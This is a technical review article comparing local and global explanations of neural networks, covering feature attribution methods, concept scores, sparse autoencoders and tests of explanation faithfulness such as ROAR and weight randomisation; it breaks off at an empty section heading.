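# Local and Global Explanations of Neural Networks: Why Attributions for One Input Can Fail Where Pooled Concepts Hold Up

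## What local and global explanations describe

An explanation of a neural network describes what the network's output depends on. Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one output for one input, for example why a network labelled a particular photograph a zebra or graded a particular patient's retina as diseased. They call it global if it covers many inputs, for example what the network relies on when it labels zebras in general. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, between a single prediction and a class of predictions, and adds that people often expect both kinds of explanation when the stakes are high, as in medicine.

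Local and global explanations are needed because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Engineers choose a training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. Someone can read every weight and still have no idea why the network labeled an image of a zebra "zebra". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it.

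Many studies report that local explanations misdescribe the network while global ones, especially those phrased in concepts such as "striped", hold up when tested. Others report the opposite. These findings are hard to reconcile partly because, in practice, the two kinds of explanation differ in more than the number of inputs they cover.

### The network and its parts

Let f be a trained network and x its input, a list of d numbers. Each number xᵢ is an input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, a value in a patient's record, or an indicator of which DNA base is at a position. Language models receive tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each one into a vector. Attribution methods usually add up the scores over that vector to give each token a single score.

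A classifier computes one raw score per class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Explanations mostly target a single logit, so f(x) below is one number. One good reason to prefer the logit to the probability is that an input's contribution to the probability can shrink when the probability is near its ceiling, even if the input is just as relevant. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two inputs feed a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the probability. When both are 100, each contributes only 0.25. The first input's contribution to the raw score is 100 in both cases.

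Each layer between the input and output computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Barez and colleagues describe a 2014 visualisation study which found that early layers in image networks detect edges and deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns. One can split the network at any layer into a lower part that turns the input x into activations and an upper part that turns those activations into the logit.

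The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the logit changes when xᵢ changes slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. The simplest kind of saliency map shows this rate for each pixel.

### Scoring the input features

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. A contribution only makes sense relative to a comparison, so most methods fix a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for pictures and an all-zero vector for text. Many authors also want the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, a property most papers call completeness.

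The cheapest attribution is gradient times input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way down to zero. If the slope changes along the way, the estimate can be completely wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

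Their own method, Integrated Gradients, uses the average slope on the way from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and all features move in proportion. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along this line. On the single-input network, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in output. For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, adding up slope times step along a path gives the difference in output between the path's two ends. The Integrated Gradients scores therefore sum to that difference by construction.

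Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the input features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The weights look forbidding but amount to something simple. Add the features one at a time in random order, note how far the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, for a fixed v, these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores and a constant offset sum to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's score never falls when a change in the model raises its contribution. Their SHAP values are the Shapley values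 for one choice of v, namely the expected output given the features in S. A common shortcut for estimating that expectation treats the features as independent, which they rarely are. Cost is the other difficulty, since d features form 2ᵈ sets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software for larger inputs has to approximate.

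LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, requires no gradients, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

1. Split the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Make many copies of the input with random pieces switched off: words deleted, patches greyed out.
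3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few terms that predicts the recorded outputs from which pieces are on. Its coefficients are the scores.

They tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection to either subject. Because the explanation covered only that post, showing that the problem was general required a count over the training set. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

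### One function, several answers

The function f = 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃ outputs 3 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0), so there is a change of 3 to account for.

The gradients are 2, x₃ and x₂, which at this input come to 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying by the features changes nothing, since all of them equal 1, so gradient times input gives 2, 1, 1. That sums to 4. The surplus comes from the product, because x₂ gets credit for the whole of it and so does x₃. (The sum does come out right for functions that simply scale with their input. Linear functions without a constant are one case, and ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers add, are another.)

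Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the path (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is 2 along the whole path. The gradients for x₂ and x₃ are both α, which averages 0.5. The scores are therefore 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 3. Shapley values give the same scores by averaging what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs can join. In every order, x₁ adds 2. x₂ adds 1 if x₃ is already present and 0 if it is not, and each case occurs in half of the orders, so its average is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for x₃.

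Setting x₂ alone to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting x₃ alone to zero, so 1 is the correct individual effect of removing either feature. Setting both to zero still reduces the product by only 1. The two features produce this effect only together, and 0.5 is each feature's even share of it, so a method that assigns one number to each feature can give either the individual effect or the share, but not both.

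LIME can give coefficients anywhere in between. Suppose the fit includes all eight on–off combinations, the linear model has a constant term, and a copy's weight shrinks by a fixed factor for every feature switched off. If that factor is close to 1, all copies count about equally, and x₂ and x₃ each get a coefficient near 0.5. If the analyst chooses a smaller factor, which concentrates the weight on copies close to the original, the coefficients approach 1 even though the function is unchanged.

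The choice of baseline similarly affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product of two features, evaluated at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns everything to the second feature, because only that feature changes between the baseline and the input. In the function above, a baseline of (0, 1, 0) changes the scores to 2, 0 and 1.

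Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

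### Concepts and latents

All of these scores attach to input features. A concept is a property that many inputs share, such as "striped", and no single pixel is striped. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, which they find by separating example images of the concept from random images. They then measure, for one image, how fast the logit rises as the activations move in that direction:

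S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's activations on image x, and h is the part of the network from that layer to the logit. The score for a whole class is the share of its images for which S(x) is positive. If the slope towards "striped" is positive in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the class-wide score is 0.9, regardless of how steep the slopes are. Whether networks store concepts as directions is an empirical question, and the answer varies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many properties for which researchers have found a direction, such as the sentiment of film reviews, and some for which they have found another shape. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

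A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields directions without anyone naming a concept first. It is a second network that rebuilds the activations a of the network under study, in two steps:

c = ReLU(W·a + b), then â = D·c + b′

The list c is usually longer than a. Training minimises the rebuilding error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the total size of c, so that only a few entries of c are active for any one input. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. Researchers use this method because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found a latent that responded mostly to apostrophes. Removing it lowered the logit for "s", as in "let's", more than any other. Two further latents covered apostrophes in other settings, such as "I'll" and "don't".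 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the neutral word "latent" because researchers have yet to establish that these entries match the model's own features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, add that one concept may spread over several latents, so an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

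### Three differences under one name

A saliency map of one zebra photograph differs from the class-wide score for "striped" in three ways. The first is scope, the range of inputs that the explanation covers, which is one photograph for the map and all zebras for the score. The second is the size of the explanatory unit, the thing that receives a score, which is a pixel in the map and a pattern that may fill half the picture in the class-wide score. The third is vocabulary, because the map uses features of the input and the class-wide score uses something inside the network. A difference in one does not require a difference in the others, as a few more explanations show.

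| Explanation | Scope | Size of unit | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | one input | single pixel | input features |
| LIME on super-pixels | one input | group of pixels | input features |
| Mean SHAP values | many inputs | single feature | input features |
| Score for one neuron | one input | single neuron | internal activations |
| Concept score for one image | one input | direction across a layer | internal concept |
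| Class-wide concept score | many inputs | direction across a layer | internal concept |

Mean SHAP values, the average size of each feature's SHAP value over a dataset, change only the scope of an ordinary attribution. This works for a table of patients, where the third column is always age. It works badly for photographs, where the same pixel can show a stripe in one picture and sky in the next, and Schrouff and colleagues warn against simply averaging pixel scores over a class. An explanation can also use larger units while its scope stays at one input. LIME does this with super-pixels, and so does XRAI, which, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, adds up the Integrated Gradients scores within each region of an image and divides by the region's area. Their survey also covers conductance, which applies the same path integral to a hidden neuron. This changes the explanation's vocabulary from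 input features to hidden neurons, but the unit is still small.

Concept scores show most clearly that an explanation's scope is separate from its vocabulary, because S(x) is computed for each image before any pooling. S(x) also shares a weakness with pixel-level gradients. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it is still a gradient, so a steep slope towards "striped" does not show how much of the prediction is due to stripes. To address this, they integrate along a path from baseline activations, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs. They use the result for single images and average it over many to get a global score.

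Scope here means the inputs an explanation covers, not the data used to build its units. A concept score for one photograph is therefore local, even though its unit comes from pooled data. Finding a concept direction takes a set of example images, and training an SAE takes activations from a great many inputs.

An experiment in which a class-wide concept score beats a saliency map has changed all three things at once, and cannot by itself show which of them helped. The statement that local attributions mislead where pooled concepts hold up therefore contains three claims about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Each could be true without the others:

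1. **Scope.** With the same units and the same vocabulary, an explanation that covers many inputs is more faithful than one that covers a single input.
2. **Size.** For the same inputs and in the same vocabulary, scores for groups are more faithful than scores for single elements.
3. **Vocabulary.** For the same inputs and with units of comparable size, scores for internal concepts are more faithful than scores for input features.

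## When an explanation counts as faithful

The claims about scope, size and vocabulary all compare how faithful different explanations are, so testing them requires a way to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its output. Suppose an engineer trains a text generator on human-written explanations, then has it comment on a classifier's decisions. The comments will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect the classifier's computation.

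Stability is different from faithfulness. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes a measure called continuity, which is the largest value of ‖g(x) − g(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖ over all inputs z close to x, where g(x) is the list of scores for x. A method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. A network can also change its output abruptly between two similar inputs, and faithful scores must then change abruptly too. When a method does badly on such a measure, it is often unclear whether the explanation or the model is at fault, which Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem.

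Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE latents in GPT-2 small. They then scored the latents with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. On a nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. To test the rankings, they increased one latent at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. No method's ranking correlated above 0.28 with the size of these shifts. Some of that gap may arise because the scores explain the probe's output, while the shifts are in GPT-2's output. Even so, methods that analyse the same probe can easily share its errors.

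### Removing features and keeping them

Nobody has a list of true scores for a real network. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the output moves as the scores imply. Many tests start from a set R of features, usually the k with the highest scores. Let x∖R be the input without those features and x_R the input with only those features. Two common measures are then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R)

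sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_R)

High comprehensiveness means that the output depends on the chosen features. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when it is low, because a low value means the chosen features alone nearly reproduce the output. A set of features can do well on one measure and less well on the other. In the earlier example f = 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, take R to be x₁ and x₂. Removing both lowers the output from 3 to 0, so comprehensiveness is as high as it can be. Keeping only those two gives an output of 2, because the product also needs x₃, so sufficiency is 1 rather than the ideal 0.

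Deletion tests repeat the removal for growing sets. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals, starting with the highest-scoring feature, the usual summary over L removals is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], with k running from 0 to L.

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, and it is high when the output drops quickly. Insertion tests instead start from a blurred copy of the image, restore the highest-scoring pixels first, and measure the area under the output curve as the output rises.

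Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the features. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the scores. Let φ be the list of scores and I a random change that someone subtracts from the input. Then

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs, so lower is better. In the example, φ·I is the sum of the scores of the removed features. Gradient times input gave scores of 2, 1 and 1, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Which method has the lower infidelity depends on which removals the tester chose. If the test removes one feature at a time, the true drops are 2, 1 and 1, so gradient times input has an infidelity of 0 and the other two methods 1/6. If the test removes every possible non-empty set of features equally often, gradient times input has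 an infidelity of 2/7 and the others 1/7, because only gradient times input counts the product twice when x₂ and x₃ are removed together.

A further family of tests checks how well something simple can stand in for the network. For LIME, the natural measure is the error of the linear model g on the altered copies z of the input, weighted by their closeness w(z) to the original:

surrogate error = Σ w(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

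Researchers test a global surrogate, such as a small decision tree fitted to the network's predictions, by comparing its predictions with the network's across a whole dataset. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use a related measure called consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its scores plus a constant always add up to the output. But a method that assigned the whole sum to the first feature, whatever the network did, would also be perfectly consistent, so a correct total doesn't show that a method divides it correctly among the features.

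Dasgupta and colleagues also show that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the data. If an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, it may be nearly always right in North America but often wrong in Australia. So even a global explanation is faithful only relative to some range of inputs.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reduce these tests to two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

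| Δ − Δ̂ | ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ is the change computed from the scores alone, and ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The comparison is valid only if training covered the kind of altered state that the intervention produces. Otherwise Δ is hard to interpret, since it may only show how the model reacts to an unfamiliar state.

Both conditions depend on which interventions are specified. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero. This satisfies agreement for small changes to x but violates it for removing the input (setting x to 0), which lowers the output by 1. Madsen and colleagues raise this objection to gradient methods in general. Their objection to methods that replace tokens with zeros or random words concerns validity instead.

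They work at Guide Labs and designed their own language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the two conditions. It is trained on text with random tokens replaced by a mask symbol, so sentences with masked words resemble its training data and masking is a valid way to remove a word. They argue against methods applied after ordinary training because nothing guarantees that the two conditions hold. That is true, but one can often measure whether a particular attribution meets them on a particular model.

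Madsen and colleagues also require the human description of a concept to be accurate. A variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its score could then correctly predict the effect of every edit even though the label misleads the reader. Pixel scores cannot fail in this way because nobody has to interpret what a pixel stands for.

### Individual effects and average effects

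Removing a pixel is easy to define, whereas removing a concept such as "good service" from a restaurant review means rewriting the review. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average effect of a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0):

CaCE = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ]

The *do* means that someone sets the concept and leaves everything else alone, rather than selecting inputs that happen to have it. The paper's example is a dataset in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A classifier that ignores cars would still have a higher "bicycle" output on images with cars, because those images tend to contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would show that they have no effect on the output.

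Goyal and colleagues tested this by training a network to classify images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring the bars gave a CaCE of zero. But Kim and colleagues' class-wide concept score, which relies on gradients along a concept direction, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues see this kind of confounding mainly as a problem for global explanations. For a single fixed image, the pixels determine the output, so correlations across images don't confound the explanation.

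The matching quantity for one input is the individual causal concept effect, which Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, introduced. If x′ is the version of x in which only the concept differs, then

ICaCE(x) = f(x′) − f(x)

and the empirical CaCE is the mean of these differences over a dataset. To get the pairs, they paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed, such as turning a rude waiter into a friendly one. For a BERT classifier that predicted star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.90 stars on average. The same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

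An average like this can be correct without describing any single case. Suppose that adding the word "lively" raises the predicted rating of every bar review by one star and lowers that of every quiet-restaurant review by one star. If there are equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero. A local explanation that gives "lively" a score of +1 for a bar review is correct for that review, but it would be marked wrong if tested against the average. If a global explanation that correctly gives the average as zero were tested against single reviews, it would be off by one star on each. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, therefore scores local explanations against ICaCE and global ones against CaCE. Scoring both against the average would favour the global explanation.

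Both scores depend on the quality of the edited versions. When people rewrite a review, they may change more than the intended aspect. Toker and colleagues avoid this by having a language model write both texts from the same causal model, with every random input held fixed. This makes the individual effect exact, but only for synthetic texts.

Many methods produce scores in arbitrary units, so comparing their sizes with measured effects would be unfair. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) propose a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness, which is met when an explanation ranks one change above another if and only if its true average effect is larger. They reasonably consider this necessary for faithfulness. If gender affects a hiring model more than experience does, an explanation that ranks experience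 higher misdescribes the model, whatever units it uses.

### Importance and direction

A score can match the size of a unit's effect on the output but have the wrong sign. Here, a unit's effect is the output with the unit minus the output without it.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Order of importance | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | +3 | −1 | A, then B | A raises, B lowers |
| First explanation | +3 | +1 | right | wrong for B |
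| Second explanation | +1 | −3 | wrong | right |

Someone could rely on the first explanation to decide which unit to study first, but not to decide which unit to strengthen to raise the output, because strengthening B would lower it. The second explanation correctly shows whether each unit raises or lowers the output, but it ranks the wrong unit first by size of effect.

Some tests cannot detect one of these errors. One deletion measure, the prediction gap on important features, uses the absolute change in output, |f(x) − f(x′)|, so a feature that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues report three distances between estimated and measured effects. Cosine distance compares only their direction, the difference in norms compares only their size, and Euclidean distance reflects both.

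In practice, scores can also have one of the two properties without the other. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested 116 latents, averaging the scores over many sentences. With a linear probe, SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the measured effects and −0.05 with their signed values. The probe's raw weights correlated at 0.10 with size and 0.41 with signed values. Only the 0.26 and the 0.41 were statistically significant. SHAP may fail on direction because its score for a linear probe is the weight times the difference between the latent's value and its background average. Over many similar sentences, that difference averages close to zero, and the sign of the average is mostly chance.

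### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with a third of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the network's confidence collapses, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the network may handle grey patches badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with ROAR (remove and retrain). The method computes attributions for all the images, removes the top-scoring pixels from both the training and test sets, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen grey patches throughout training, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried useful information.

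Surprisingly, many popular attribution methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* and argue that the test is partly at fault. For example, pointed ears might be strong evidence for "cat" and weaker evidence for "fox". On cat photographs, the ears get high scores, so ROAR erases them. On fox photographs, they get negative scores because they favor "cat" over "fox", so ROAR leaves them in. The new network can then learn that pointed ears mean "fox", and its accuracy remains high even though the attributions were correct. Redundancy causes a similar problem, since accuracy may not drop until every copy of the same information is gone, as Hooker and colleagues note.

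Another problem with ROAR is that it measures what a retrained network can learn from the remaining data, whereas an attribution is meant to describe the original network. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out that ROAR also does not directly assess the explanation of any specific input, because it produces one accuracy figure for a whole dataset. Sarpong and Commey still rate it among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, although the computation needed for retraining has limited it to small experiments.

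No single test has replaced it. Cai and colleagues keep the top-scoring features instead of removing them, and retrain only the network's final layer. They use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated Gradients came first in all three of their small experiments, as they expected from theory, and they take this as a sign that the test works. This reasoning is somewhat circular if the aim is to find the best attribution method. On a larger image model, Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients did about as badly as random removal.

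Another successor, ROAD, fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings so that the image looks more natural. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, uses ROAD because plain insertion and deletion create artefacts and ROAR requires too much computation. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) likewise argues for keeping altered inputs within the training distribution.

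ROAR and ROAD both tend to give better scores to blurred attribution maps, which can distort comparisons between small units and large ones. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the tests. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The likely reason is that blurring groups the removed pixels together, and removing a solid patch hides more of an object than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when the missing half was one random rectangle. An explanation that scores whole regions could therefore beat one that scores pixels merely because its regions are solid.

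### When the tests contradict each other

Different tests can favour different explanations even when no input is unusual. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem for this reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give the most systematic treatment in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They rewrote eight existing tests in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs the test compares with the original, how it evaluates the model's response to each, and how it combines the results into one number. They also used a single function of four features to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another.

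The function outputs 20 for the full input. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three sets of scores and applied sufficiency and comprehensiveness to the two top-scoring features in each:

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
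| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Which set of scores is best depends on the test. The first set matches the single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other. Removing one of them lowers the output by only 2 or 1, while removing both lowers it by 19. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both reflect this joint effect, but infidelity does not, because the proof computes it from single-feature removals. The function is otherwise well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers the output. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks.

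Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests measure different properties, rather than one hidden quantity imperfectly. A highlighted set of words can mean that the output depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. The attribution method does not determine which meaning applies, so the tester has to choose one based on what the explanation is for.

When US lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments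 and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would fix that notice but fail on others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting just one doesn't remove it. Neither factor would then appear to matter, although together they account for the whole penalty.

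## Evidence that attributions for a single input mislead

The case against feature attributions began with image classifiers. In 2017 and 2018, three papers reported that saliency maps could stay the same when the network changed completely, or change even though the prediction did not. Other researchers then found faults in some of these tests. Much of the later work uses a stricter design, in which researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution highlights it.

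### Random weights

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify images of digits and clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from output to input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

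The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the input, which produces crisp pictures of the object. Those pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces very similar pictures.

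With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a photographed bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. But the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from the baseline), so the input remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero and gets a score of zero from any network. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could therefore mistake a random network for a trained one.

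Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had determined the outcome. A digit is the only thing in its image, so a map from a random network and a correct map from a trained one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which these maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave maps that clearly differed from a random network's. The comparisons were made by eye on example images, but they are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

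Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is the similarity measure, SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. For each patch it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the factor. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

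The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful score for those pixels is zero both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers carry information past a randomised one, and the outputs stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should stay similar too. When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions instead of randomising weights, the ranking of methods reversed, and Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

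The randomisation test can still expose a method that never depends on the network. It cannot rank the methods that do.

### Shifted inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for values from −1 to 0, adjusting only the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift in the input. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, so their attributions should arguably match too.

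For a pixel with a weight of 1, gradient times input gives a score equal to the pixel's value. In the original coding, a white pixel scores 1 and a black one 0. In the shifted coding, they score 0 and −1. The empty black background now gets the score with the larger magnitude, although the network's output is the same as before.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test with a constant shift because neither multiplies by the input. Gradient times input failed. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. It passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they had tried.

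These results count more against careless choices of baseline than against Integrated Gradients itself. If the analyst shifts the baseline by the same pattern as the data, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, and so do the scores. The analyst can only do this by knowing how the data was preprocessed. Guided Backpropagation passed the shift test but failed weight randomisation, so passing either test alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

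### Changes too small to see

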